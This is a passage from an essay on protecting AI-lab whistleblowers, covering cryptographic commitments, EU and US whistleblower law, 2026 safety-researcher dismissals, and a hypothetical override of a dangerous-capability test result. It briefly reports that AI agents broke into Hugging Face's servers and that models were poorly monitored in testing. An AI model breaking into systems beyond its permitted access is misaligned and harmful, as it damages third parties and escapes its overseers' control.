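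Cryptography may eventually do part of the auditor's work. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the developer publishes commitments to its weights and training data, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the weights came from training. A developer that had committed to a file of zeros could not produce this proof. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes checking the hash of the weights whenever the model answers, so that users know it is the same model that passed the published tests. The time needed to generate proofs is still a serious obstacle. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), full proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters.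 The paper's sampling method cuts this to milliseconds by replacing full proof with statistical checks.

### What a hash cannot do

Carlini and colleagues say that their own commitments prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Tadi and colleagues likewise exclude data that were already wrong when the owner hashed them. If an alarming test report matches a hash committed in March, the hash shows what the report said then. But the test may have been badly designed, and the managers who ignored it may have had good reasons, so an investigator still has to find out whether anyone did wrong.

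If the employer deletes the file, the employee is left with a 64-character hash and her own account of what the file said. Whether the employer deletes it depends on the penalty. Suppose a report would cost a company 20 million if it came out. If the company deletes the report, investigators have a 0.3 chance of proving it, and the fine is 10 million. Deletion then costs 3 million on average, so a company that cares only about money deletes the report. The fine would have to exceed about 67 million to make keeping the report cheaper. The commitment may raise the chance of proof, because investigators know which file to look for in backups and access logs and can recognise a surviving copy with certainty. But if the employee mentions her commitment before anyone has ordered the company to preserve its records, she also gives it a reason to delete the file.

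Somebody also needs the power to demand the document. Juels and Kaliski note that a storage company can pass every check and then refuse to hand over the file, and North Korea could stop opening entries at any time. Its refusal would at least be visible, whereas an employer that ignores a former employee's request has broken no promise. A commitment is therefore about as useful as the legal duties to keep records and produce them.

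A commitment deters retaliation only indirectly. The employee has nothing to release, so she cannot threaten to publish, but she can make it more likely that a regulator or tribunal will believe her. But a commitment poses almost no risk to the public, because nobody outside the developer ever holds the weights or the hazardous finding.

Finally, she may not be allowed to make the commitment. Her employer's security software may record that she ran a hashing program on the file, and sending the hash outside may breach a confidentiality agreement that covers anything derived from company documents. The employer could cite FTC staff, who have warned that hashing personal data does not make it anonymous. She could correctly reply that a hash made with a secret random value reveals nothing about the text, but a court might care more about whether she had permission. She would do well to ask a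 lawyer before she hashes anything. She could also write down the report's title, date and location from memory and leave the note with the lawyer. The note would not prove the report's wording, but a regulator could use it to identify which document to demand.

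## Laws that decide when a whistleblower may go public

The law determines whether an employee may send a hash or a document outside her company. Whistleblower statutes are themselves a kind of conditional disclosure, in which legislators have chosen the trigger and who may receive the information. They protect her from dismissal and lawsuits if she meets the conditions, but she may lose that protection if she publishes too early or tells the wrong person, even if everything she said was true.

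### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards for the national laws of the member states. It covers people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach within the Directive's scope. She also has to use one of the routes it provides. The ordinary route has three steps:

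1. She can report inside the company. Employers with 50 or more workers must have a channel for this, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that.
2. She reports to a national authority, either after the internal report or straight away. The authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
3. If nobody has taken appropriate action by then, she may publish.

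An employee who reports internally and then to the authority may wait more than nine months before she can publish, while one who starts with the authority waits three or six. An internal report alone is not enough, however long the company ignores it. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the Directive for people working in AI, write that she may publish if she has reported "internally or externally" without result. But Article 15 always requires a report to the authority on this route, so an employee who followed the guide could publish too soon.

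A whistleblower may publish at once if she reasonably believes the breach may be "an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because the damage would be irreversible. She may also do so if she reasonably believes a report to the authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

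Dismissal alone therefore does not meet the Directive's conditions for going public. Someone who tells her employer "dismiss me and this goes to the newspapers" cannot count on protection for the publication unless one of those conditions is met. An automatic release fits these rules badly, because no program can judge whether an authority has acted appropriately. A time-locked file would open even if the authority had stepped in, and the whistleblower could lose her protection.

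The Directive separately prohibits retaliation, including transfers, poor appraisals, withheld promotions and industry blacklists (Article 19), small steps that would never set off a dead-man switch. If a whistleblower shows that she reported and then suffered a detriment, the court presumes that the two are connected, and the employer has to prove that it had proper grounds. No contract can waive these rights.

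The Directive lifts a whistleblower's confidentiality duties, including those that protect trade secrets, only where she reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. A summary of an alarming test would probably qualify, but it is hard to see how a full set of model weights could. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information unless obtaining it was itself a crime. An employee who copies a report she can open in the course of her work is usually safe from such liability, but one who breaks into a colleague's account faces the same problem as Rui Pinto. The Directive does not change the rules on classified information, so it would not have helped Snowden.

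### Breaches of the AI Act since August 2026

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces the text. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Act itself, set 2 August 2026 as its general date of application. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left Article 87 and its date unchanged. According to the Commission statement quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, protection covers reports about infringements of the Act only from 2 August 2026. Earlier reports had protection only if they also concerned a subject the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

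According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, has had formal powers to investigate their developers since the same day. An employee could report, for instance, that a developer doesn't adequately protect a model with systemic risk from theft, which Koivula and Koch give as an example of a breach.

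One of the three remaining uncertainties is national law. The Directive works through each member state's legislation, and Koivula and Koch expected some countries to be slow to add the AI Act to theirs. An employee in such a country would have to argue that Article 87 applies directly because it is part of a regulation.

The stage of development also matters. The text of the Act hosted by the Emerging Technology Observatory excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If a weapons-related test of an unreleased model gives an alarming result, there may be no infringement to report. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether risks from purely internal use qualify. But the Directive covers potential breaches that are "very likely to occur", so a whistleblower has a better case once the company has set a release date.

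The meaning of "appropriate action" is also unclear. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. If the Office is still talking to the developer after three months, a court might well find that it has acted, and a whistleblower who had published would then not qualify under the three-step route.

A whistleblower can report to the AI Office directly. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports with supporting documents from people who have a professional connection to a developer, and lets them answer questions without giving their names. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office has seven working days to confirm receipt, 14 to decide whether it is competent, and three months, or exceptionally six, to give feedback. The Directive treats a report to an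 EU body like a report to a national authority, although Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection.

The July 2026 amendment also gives the AI Office the kind of powers that a sealed commitment depends on. For AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, the office can inspect premises in the EU, copy records and order the company to retain documents.

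### The sealed complaint under the False Claims Act

The US False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government, uses a court as the trustee. It would apply if, for example, an AI developer sold a model to a federal agency after lying about a safety test that the contract required, but not merely because a model is dangerous.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 932*, the whistleblower files her complaint with the court under seal, without serving it on the company. She gives the Attorney General and the local US Attorney a copy and a written disclosure of substantially all her material evidence. The government then has 60 days to decide whether to take over the case.

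In practice the seal lasts longer. The US Department of Justice says it usually asks the judge for extensions of six months at a time, and a court decision on Justia describes a case in which the extensions came to more than 400 days. According to the decision, the seal lets the government find out whether it is already investigating, and decide whether to join, before the company knows about the case. Afterwards the court unseals the complaint and the company receives it.

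The evidence goes in a disclosure statement, which the Justice Department notes is not filed in court and is not available to the defendant. The complaint will become public, so if the finding is hazardous, the complaint should state only that a dangerous result existed and that the company lied about it. If the government needs the method at all, it belongs in the disclosure statement, where fewer people will see it.

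If the government takes over the case, the whistleblower receives 15 to 25% of what it recovers, according to the US Department of Justice (2011). An employer that punishes her for taking lawful steps to bring the case must reinstate her and pay her double back pay with interest, special damages and legal fees, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute.

In return she gives up control of the case. The government can settle or dismiss it over her objection, after a hearing, but she cannot settle or drop it without the government's consent. She therefore could not promise the company her silence, even if it offered to pay.

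She can also damage her case by publishing. The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* notes that the Act bars copycat suits and suits based on old news. If the allegations are already public, the court must dismiss her suit unless she was their original source. If she talks to the press while the complaint is under seal, the judge may choose a lesser penalty than dismissal, according to a decision summarized by Severson & Werson. But an insurance file that opened by accident while the seal was in place would give the company a good argument for a penalty.

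### Trade secrets and the recipients who count

Much of what an AI developer's employee knows is a trade secret, meaning information that has economic value because the company keeps it secret. In the United States, disclosing a trade secret unlawfully can lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given a whistleblower immunity if she discloses the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to an attorney, and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (quoted in the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*). She may also include the secret in a complaint filed under seal, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025).

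A public insurance file fails these conditions even while it is encrypted, because its holders are neither officials nor attorneys and the employee's purpose is to protect herself. A private trustee, such as a friend, a journalist or a charity, does not qualify as a recipient either. The immunity covers disclosures that reach an official "indirectly", so the employee might argue that a friend was only a messenger. That argument is weak if she told the friend to keep the file until something happened to her.

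A whistleblower who leaves the file with a lawyer meets the condition about recipients but may not meet the one about purpose. If she asks the lawyer whether the company has broken the law and how to report it, the immunity clearly covers her. If she tells the lawyer to send the file to a newspaper when she is dismissed, a court could find that reporting was not her only purpose, and the newspaper would not be a permitted recipient anyway.

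The immunity is also limited to trade-secret law. It does not excuse hacking or other unauthorized access, and because it requires a suspected violation, it does not cover reports of dangers that no law forbids. Wilson and colleagues point out that the techniques used to train a model are plainly trade secrets, but the finding that the model poses a substantial risk may not be. An employee who reports the finding without revealing the techniques may not need the immunity.

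### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal bill

The US has no general federal law protecting whistleblowers in private companies. California's Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of law to the government or within the company. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the most important protection for employees of leading AI developers. The law's main gap is that many AI risks involve no legal violation.

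SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, fills part of that gap. It protects employees of these developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company authorized to investigate. The report must concern a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for an injunction and recover legal fees if she wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

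Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, explain that a catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in damage. An early draft set the threshold at 100 people. They criticize the law for counting only certain ways a model could contribute to such harm. The Institute for Law & AI criticized the draft using the example of a model that gives terrorists expert help with conventional explosives, and it is still unclear whether a fixed list covers cases like this.

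New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It appears to add no whistleblower protection of its own, so employees there rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. This is broader than SB 53 in several ways:

- It covers employees, former employees and some contractors in every industry.
- It protects reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law.
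- It protects someone who threatens to report to a supervisor or a public body, as well as someone who has done so.

The third point is rare and valuable because it gives a whistleblower some protection from dismissal for making a conditional warning, although she would still have to word it to avoid extortion. She normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger or likely destruction of evidence. If her employer retaliates, she can sue for reinstatement, back pay and damages.

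The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2025 but not passed, would cover employees, former employees and contractors nationwide. According to Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), it would protect reports made to officials or within the company, but probably not reports to the media or watchdog groups. Protected reports could concern a failure to respond to substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, or security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal model weights. A nondisclosure agreement could not override these protections.

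The bill would send retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor and let the employee go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The deadline addresses delays like the one Wilson and colleagues report, in which a Labor Department agency took nearly four years to investigate the complaint of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. Employees who won their complaints could get their jobs back, with double back pay.

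Double back pay may not deter an AI company much. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for an engineer at Anthropic at about 557,000 dollars a year, of which 44 to 57% is equity. If half of an engineer's pay is equity and a court doubles only the salary, the award for a year is 557,000 dollars, which only replaces what she lost. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably count equity, but they want statutes to settle the point. Even if the court doubled her whole package, the company would pay about 1.1 million dollars. The company in the first section's example gained 2 million by retaliating, so it would retaliate even if it were certain to lose.

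Ganz and Koch therefore propose fines in proportion to revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, a 0.1% fine would be $5 million, which would deter it if its chance of having to pay were above 40%. Unlike the threat of a leak, a fine does not require anyone to release information, so it creates no risk for the public.

### Where the documents go

The same documents can be lawful evidence or an unlawful leak, depending on who receives them first.

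| Recipient | EU Directive | US trade-secret immunity | False Claims Act | SB 53 and the federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Not yet a report; national rules on legal privilege apply | Yes, if in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation | Protects lawful preparation of a case | No specific protection until a report reaches a listed recipient |
| Regulator | Yes | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, through the sealed filing | Yes, for the dangers each covers |
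| Charity | Not a report to an authority | No | No sealed filing, so no share of the recovery | No |
| Public | Only when Article 15 allows it | No | May bar the suit | No |

A charity fits especially badly into the European scheme because an employee who makes a confidential deposit with one has neither reported to an authority nor made a public disclosure. Article 4 protects people who help a whistleblower in a work-related context, but Koivula and Koch point out that it covers only individuals, not organizations. The charity can still act on what it learns. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, public interest organizations may use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* if the complaint concerns an AI system that the AI Office supervises. The charity's complaint could start an inquiry, but it would not clearly give the employee the status of someone who had reported.

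Under US law, trade-secret immunity covers an employee who gives one of Psst's lawyers a document in confidence about a suspected violation, but not one who gives the same document to a journalist in the SafeBox Network.

European and American whistleblower laws differ most on public disclosure. Ganz and Koch, who advise against protecting it in an American bill, overstate in calling such protection "unprecedented in the US", because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the law for federal employees protected an air marshal who had gone to a reporter. But employees of AI developers have no comparable federal right, so one in San Francisco could lose her job and savings over a warning to the press that might be lawful in Paris.

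## Which design could protect an employee of an AI developer

Whistleblower laws mostly help an employee after her employer has punished her. A conditional disclosure is meant to prevent the punishment, so its value to an employee of an AI developer depends on which punishments she is likely to face.

### What AI employees have faced

In 2024 OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly 2 million dollars at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and Bullock and Arnold add that it apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. Like an insurance file, the terms were a conditional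 arrangement, but here the company held the equity and offered it in return for the employee's silence. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI risks.

OpenAI had also fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that April over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

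Several of the 2026 disputes are about dismissals. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her objections played no part in the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In June, a former engineer sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He says he repeatedly warned about safety and discriminatory bias in Grok, the company's chatbot, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

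Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his equity to leave. He had worked there for four months, and Anthropic's stock vests after six, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Nobody punished him, but when a company pays largely in equity, it is expensive to leave before that equity vests.

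The best-documented dispute began after OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation, and Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact. On 1 October OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI began looking for the source of a leak after a technology news site published claims about the design of its latest model. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous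 meetings and fired them. Balesni says he sent Greenblatt a proposal, with the company's secrets removed, after OpenAI authorized him to discuss it. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the site, and the three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI says it fired the three employees for breaking clear policies on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that they had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Korbak says OpenAI gave him a reason without details and that "nothing was put in writing" (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). Wang said colleagues were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because neither side has published the evidence.

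None of the press reports on these cases mentions an insurance file, a dead-man switch or an escrow. One of these people may have set one up privately, but an arrangement cannot deter an employer that doesn't know about it.

### Why a dead-man switch guards against the wrong harm

These accounts involve dismissal, lost equity, phone inspections, contracts that require silence, and damaged reputations. None involves violence or detention, the harms a dead-man switch is suited to deter. Dismissal does not change the chance of release, so p1 equals p0 and the threat has no deterrent value.

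Ganz and Koch describe two further problems that a switch would not solve. Many employees of AI companies in the United States are not citizens, and one who is dismissed may lose her visa and have to leave the country before a court hears her case. Safety researchers also report risks as part of their ordinary work, and in some states an employer can argue that the whistleblower law does not cover such reports because they are "duty speech", meaning speech that is part of the employee's job.

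A dead-man switch could even make it easier to dismiss an employee. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the pair's use of disappearing messages as a reason for firing them, and many outsiders doubted that this was misconduct. If investigators had instead found an encrypted archive of company documents and a program set to publish the key, OpenAI would have had a reason that few people would dispute.

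After a dismissal, an employee most needs proof of what she reported and when. In each of the 2026 dismissals at OpenAI, the company gave a reason unrelated to safety. Ganz and Koch recommend a rule, modelled on a Californian one, under which the law presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. An employee benefits from such a rule only if she can show the date of her report.

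### A test result that managers override

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose safety test shows that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds weak safeguards and publicly misstates the result. They conclude that it is highly uncertain whether this would be illegal.

Suppose that in March a developer tests a new model on 100 weapons-related tasks. Under its published policy, a model that completes 50 or more will not go on sale without extra safeguards. The model completes 60. Two managers decide that the graders were too generous, put 30 in the public safety report, and release the model in April. An employee on the test team thinks the graders were right. Seven of her colleagues also know the original figure.

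The evidence for her claim is of four kinds:

- The existence and date of the test report. A short statement can give its title, its date, where the company stores it, and the two figures.
- The decision messages, in which the managers explain why they changed the result.
- The hazardous details, meaning the questions put to the model and its answers, some of which may contain a working method.
- The model weights, which investigators need only if they want to run the test again.

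She has to take only a description of the report out of the company, because an authority with the power to demand records can check everything else on the developer's premises. The check could go as follows:

1. She gives a lawyer a dated statement describing the report and the override. If the lawyer agrees that it is lawful, she adds a commitment to the report's text.
2. The lawyer sends the statement to an authority before the company learns of it.
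3. The authority orders the company to preserve all its records of the test, and to hand over the report with the model's answers blacked out and the messages sent between the test and the release.
4. It compares the figure in the report with the published one. If they differ, it has confirmed the central fact without anyone outside the company having read a dangerous answer.
5. If the company defends the lower figure, specialists regrade a sample of the answers on its premises.
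6. If they still disagree, the specialists repeat the test on the March version of the model, again at the company.

The specialists need to regrade only a few answers. If the managers were right, only 30 of the 60 answers that the graders passed deserved to pass, and the chance that the specialists would pass at least 16 of 20 picked at random from those 60 is about 0.1%. A score of 50 out of 100 in a repeat of the whole test would be even stronger evidence, because a model that really completes 30% of such tasks would reach that score only about once in 40,000 attempts if the tasks are independent. A low score in the repeat would be weaker evidence, since testers who prompt a model less skilfully get worse results from it.

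Outsiders have already begun to examine sensitive records in this way. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, look at internal records of the Hugging Face attack, and their report described its scale without an employee having to leak anything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, a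 subject close to that of the hypothetical test.

The messages about the decision would be the hardest evidence to get. METR cannot see legally privileged information at Anthropic, and government authorities usually cannot demand it either. If managers had asked the company's lawyers whether they could publish the figure of 30, they might be able to withhold that part of the discussion, but the authority would still have the two figures.

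*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October. According to the letter, which cites *The New York Times*, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. When OpenAI answered an earlier letter in August, it did not mention these warnings. Anyone checking this account needs the warnings, their dates and the replies, but not the model weights or a hazardous finding.

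### Six designs compared

The employee in the hypothetical could use any of six designs. The last column covers the punishments that AI employees have faced, mainly dismissal and loss of equity.

| Design | Deterrence | Uncontrolled copies | False triggers | Legal risk | Help against the retaliation that occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public encrypted file | Weak, because few would believe she would publish a dangerous method | Thousands | A leaked key opens every copy | Very high | None; it gives the employer a reason to fire her |
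| Automatic switch | Only against killing or detention | Few before release, unlimited after | Frequent | Very high | None |
| Lawyer or charity holding documents | Slight | One or more outside the developer's security | Rare, because a person decides | Moderate with a lawyer, high with a charity | Good if the holder is a lawyer who can act for her |
| Several trustees who can release only to a named authority | Moderate if the authority is powerful | Encrypted copies that only the authority can read | Rare, and only the authority sees the result | Moderate | Some, because the evidence survives her dismissal |
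| Matching reports | None until a match | None if the reports omit secrets | Fake reports | Low | Good after a match, little before |
| Dated statement with commitments, records staying at the company | Indirect | None | Nearly harmless | Lowest | Best proof of what she reported and when |

An encrypted public file would be too dangerous to spread if the employee included the hazardous answers. If she left them out, she would have no reason to scatter encrypted copies, because she could send the same material to an authority today. A threat to publish the answers would also be hard to believe from someone who reported the test because she feared misuse of the model, since few people would expect her to release a weapons method over the loss of her job. The company would put p1 near zero, while the public would bear the whole risk that the key leaks.

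An automatic switch has the same problem and can also go off by mistake. Someone might kill or coerce the owner to get the contents. That danger was probably not decisive in Snowden's case, but it would be serious if word got out that the switch held model weights.

A human trustee removes most of the false triggers. The choice between a lawyer and a charity matters because US trade-secret immunity can cover a confidential disclosure to an attorney but not one to a charity's ordinary staff. Some organizations also don't want to hold documents. *Psst*, an entry in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's directory, says that the Psst Safe does not accept "document dumps" and that Psst may not suit cases with classified information. Psst has lawyers admitted in California, New York and Washington, and a small fund for defending whistleblowers.

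Unlike a stored file, a lawyer can object to a phone inspection, advise an employee when to report, or go to court the day after a dismissal. But a law office is unlikely to protect files as well as an AI developer does. It may be acceptable to keep a copy of the test report there with the answers blacked out, but not the full report or the weights.

Several trustees can protect a document better than one can. Suppose each trustee independently has a 0.8 chance of agreeing to release it after a genuine trigger and a 0.1 chance of agreeing to release it by mistake. If the owner uses secret sharing so that three of five trustees have to agree, the chance of release after a genuine trigger rises from 0.8 with one trustee to about 0.94, and the chance of a mistaken release falls from 0.1 to about 0.009. If she also encrypts the document to the authority's key before splitting access, only the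 authority can read it, even after a mistaken release.

The trigger still has to be lawful. If the trustees send the evidence to a regulator only when the company fires the employee, she is offering to keep it from the regulator in exchange for her job, which brings back the extortion problem. A better trigger is the company telling the regulator that the test report does not exist after being ordered to produce it. The employee then demands nothing from the company, and she withholds no warning, because the regulator already has her statement. This design protects the evidence, and it deters the company from lying to the regulator more than from firing her. Lawyers would again be the safest trustees under trade-secret law. She would still have had to copy a document, and she could be fired for the copying alone.

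A match is more likely in the hypothetical than in the case of four insiders in the section on allegation escrows. If each of her seven colleagues has a 5% chance of depositing a report, she has a 30% chance of a match. But while she waits, she has not reported to anyone the law recognizes. If the company dismisses her during that time for another stated reason, she has less evidence to show a court. She can avoid this by making her own report now and asking Psst to look for colleagues afterwards.

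A dated statement puts almost nothing at risk if it leaks, because it contains two figures and a file location but no method. The company cannot call it theft of a model or a weapons secret, although it may still call it a breach of confidence. Sending the statement to a state Attorney General also makes it harder for the company to use the duty-speech argument, which holds that the law does not cover what she says as part of her job. Writing up a test is part of her job, but sending that statement is not.

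A design that gets an employee's statement to an authority would not reliably prevent her dismissal. Balesni says he removed company secrets from what he shared and was authorized to speak to Greenblatt, and OpenAI fired him anyway. Once an authority has the statement, firing her no longer keeps the matter secret, but it can still frighten others, as a prison sentence for Snowden would have done. Korbak told the *Wall Street Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and raise safety concerns. OpenAI denies that it meant to frighten anyone, but a dismissal can have that effect whatever its purpose.

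The statement therefore helps her mainly in the dispute that follows. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI gave him no written reason and no details he could respond to. An employee in his position could write down what was said on the exit call the same day and send the note to her lawyer, who would already hold a dated record of her concerns. She could use this sequence of documents to challenge the company's explanation, and ask a court to order the company to produce its own record of the decision.

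She also has to decide when to report. An employee two months from vesting has a strong financial reason to wait, as Coxon's case shows, and someone whose visa depends on her employer may want to find a new sponsor first. But the released model will be in use while she waits. None of the six designs resolves this conflict, though a law that protected equity and visas would reduce it.

### If the authority is weak or captured

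The dated statement works only if someone is able and willing to demand the records. In the United States that is a serious weakness. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord the heads of leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The federal whistleblower bill was still pending in early November, after Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Ganz and Koch warn that an agency without technical expertise in AI may respond weakly even if it wants to act.

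Bullock and Arnold report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, has paid more than 2.2 billion dollars to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The commission can also compel companies to produce records. In 2025, Bullock and Arnold considered the US government's comparable powers over AI almost nonexistent.

The employee can depend less on any one authority by reporting to several. If each of three recipients has a 30% chance of acting, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is about 66%. But if each also has a 10% chance of telling the company about her, her chance of exposure is about 27%. Extra recipients also increase the danger to the public if she sends the full test report rather than a statement that omits the hazardous details.

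More recipients will soon have the power to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November and have promised to investigate and subpoena technology companies. The 20 House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October could only ask for answers, but from January 2027 committees their party controls will be able to demand them. The roundup also reports that Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states. A lawyer would have to check which of these recipients the relevant whistleblower law covers, since Ganz and Koch still list disclosure to members of Congress among the things a good law should protect.

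Embedded evaluators are another possible recipient and already have the technical skill that agencies may lack. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR, except for categories such as model designs, so an employee could describe the override to METR without breaking company rules. However, the companies choose the evaluators. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

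These replies fail if every recipient is indifferent, under pressure or too slow. Committees need time to organize, and some incoming committee leaders were already defending their own jurisdictions against a proposed AI panel. A captured authority could warn the company and leave her exposed. She could then publish the statement, but she would have no protection in most of the United States and might lose her career. The statement would still give the public only an accusation, not a weapons method.

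### If the company deletes the records

A commitment is of little use once the document no longer exists, so in the hypothetical the authority demands preservation of the document before the company learns of the statement. That works only if the authority acts quickly and doesn't warn the company.

How much a single order would preserve depends on how the company communicates. AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025) quotes Calvin French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI until 2025, as saying that everything there ran on Slack, a workplace chat system, and that he received about 10 emails in his time there. An order covering one such system could preserve most of the messages about decisions. But an administrator could also delete them from one place, and managers who decided by phone or with disappearing messages would leave nothing to preserve. OpenAI treated disappearing messages as suspicious when its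 researchers used them, and investigators could reasonably treat managers' use of them the same way.

If the company in the hypothetical deleted the March test report, it could still repeat the test, because it is selling the model and so must still have the weights. If it does so for the authority and the model again completes about 60 tasks, the published figure of 30 is probably wrong. A later version may behave differently, which is a good reason to ask for the tested version to be preserved. The employee does not need a copy of the weights for this.

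A repeat cannot prove that the managers knew. If the report and messages are gone, that part of the claim depends on witnesses. If each of her seven colleagues independently has a 30% chance of confirming the override in an interview, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If fear cuts each colleague's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one will confirm it drops to 30%. Wang said after her dismissal that she worried employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

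METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help, but such interviews have limits. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study that AIWI summarizes, considers interviews as a way to check whether states obey AI agreements. It points out that the inspected party can make them less reliable by controlling who is available and willing to speak. A company that has just fired one witness has shown the others that they may be fired for speaking too. If the archive were empty and her seven colleagues stayed silent, her claim about the managers would remain unproven.

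### If nobody believes a statement without documents

People evidently listened to Coxon even though he published no secret documents. His resignation post drew more than 115 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). In October Coxon told the New York City Council that companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes" (AFP, *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower*, 2026).

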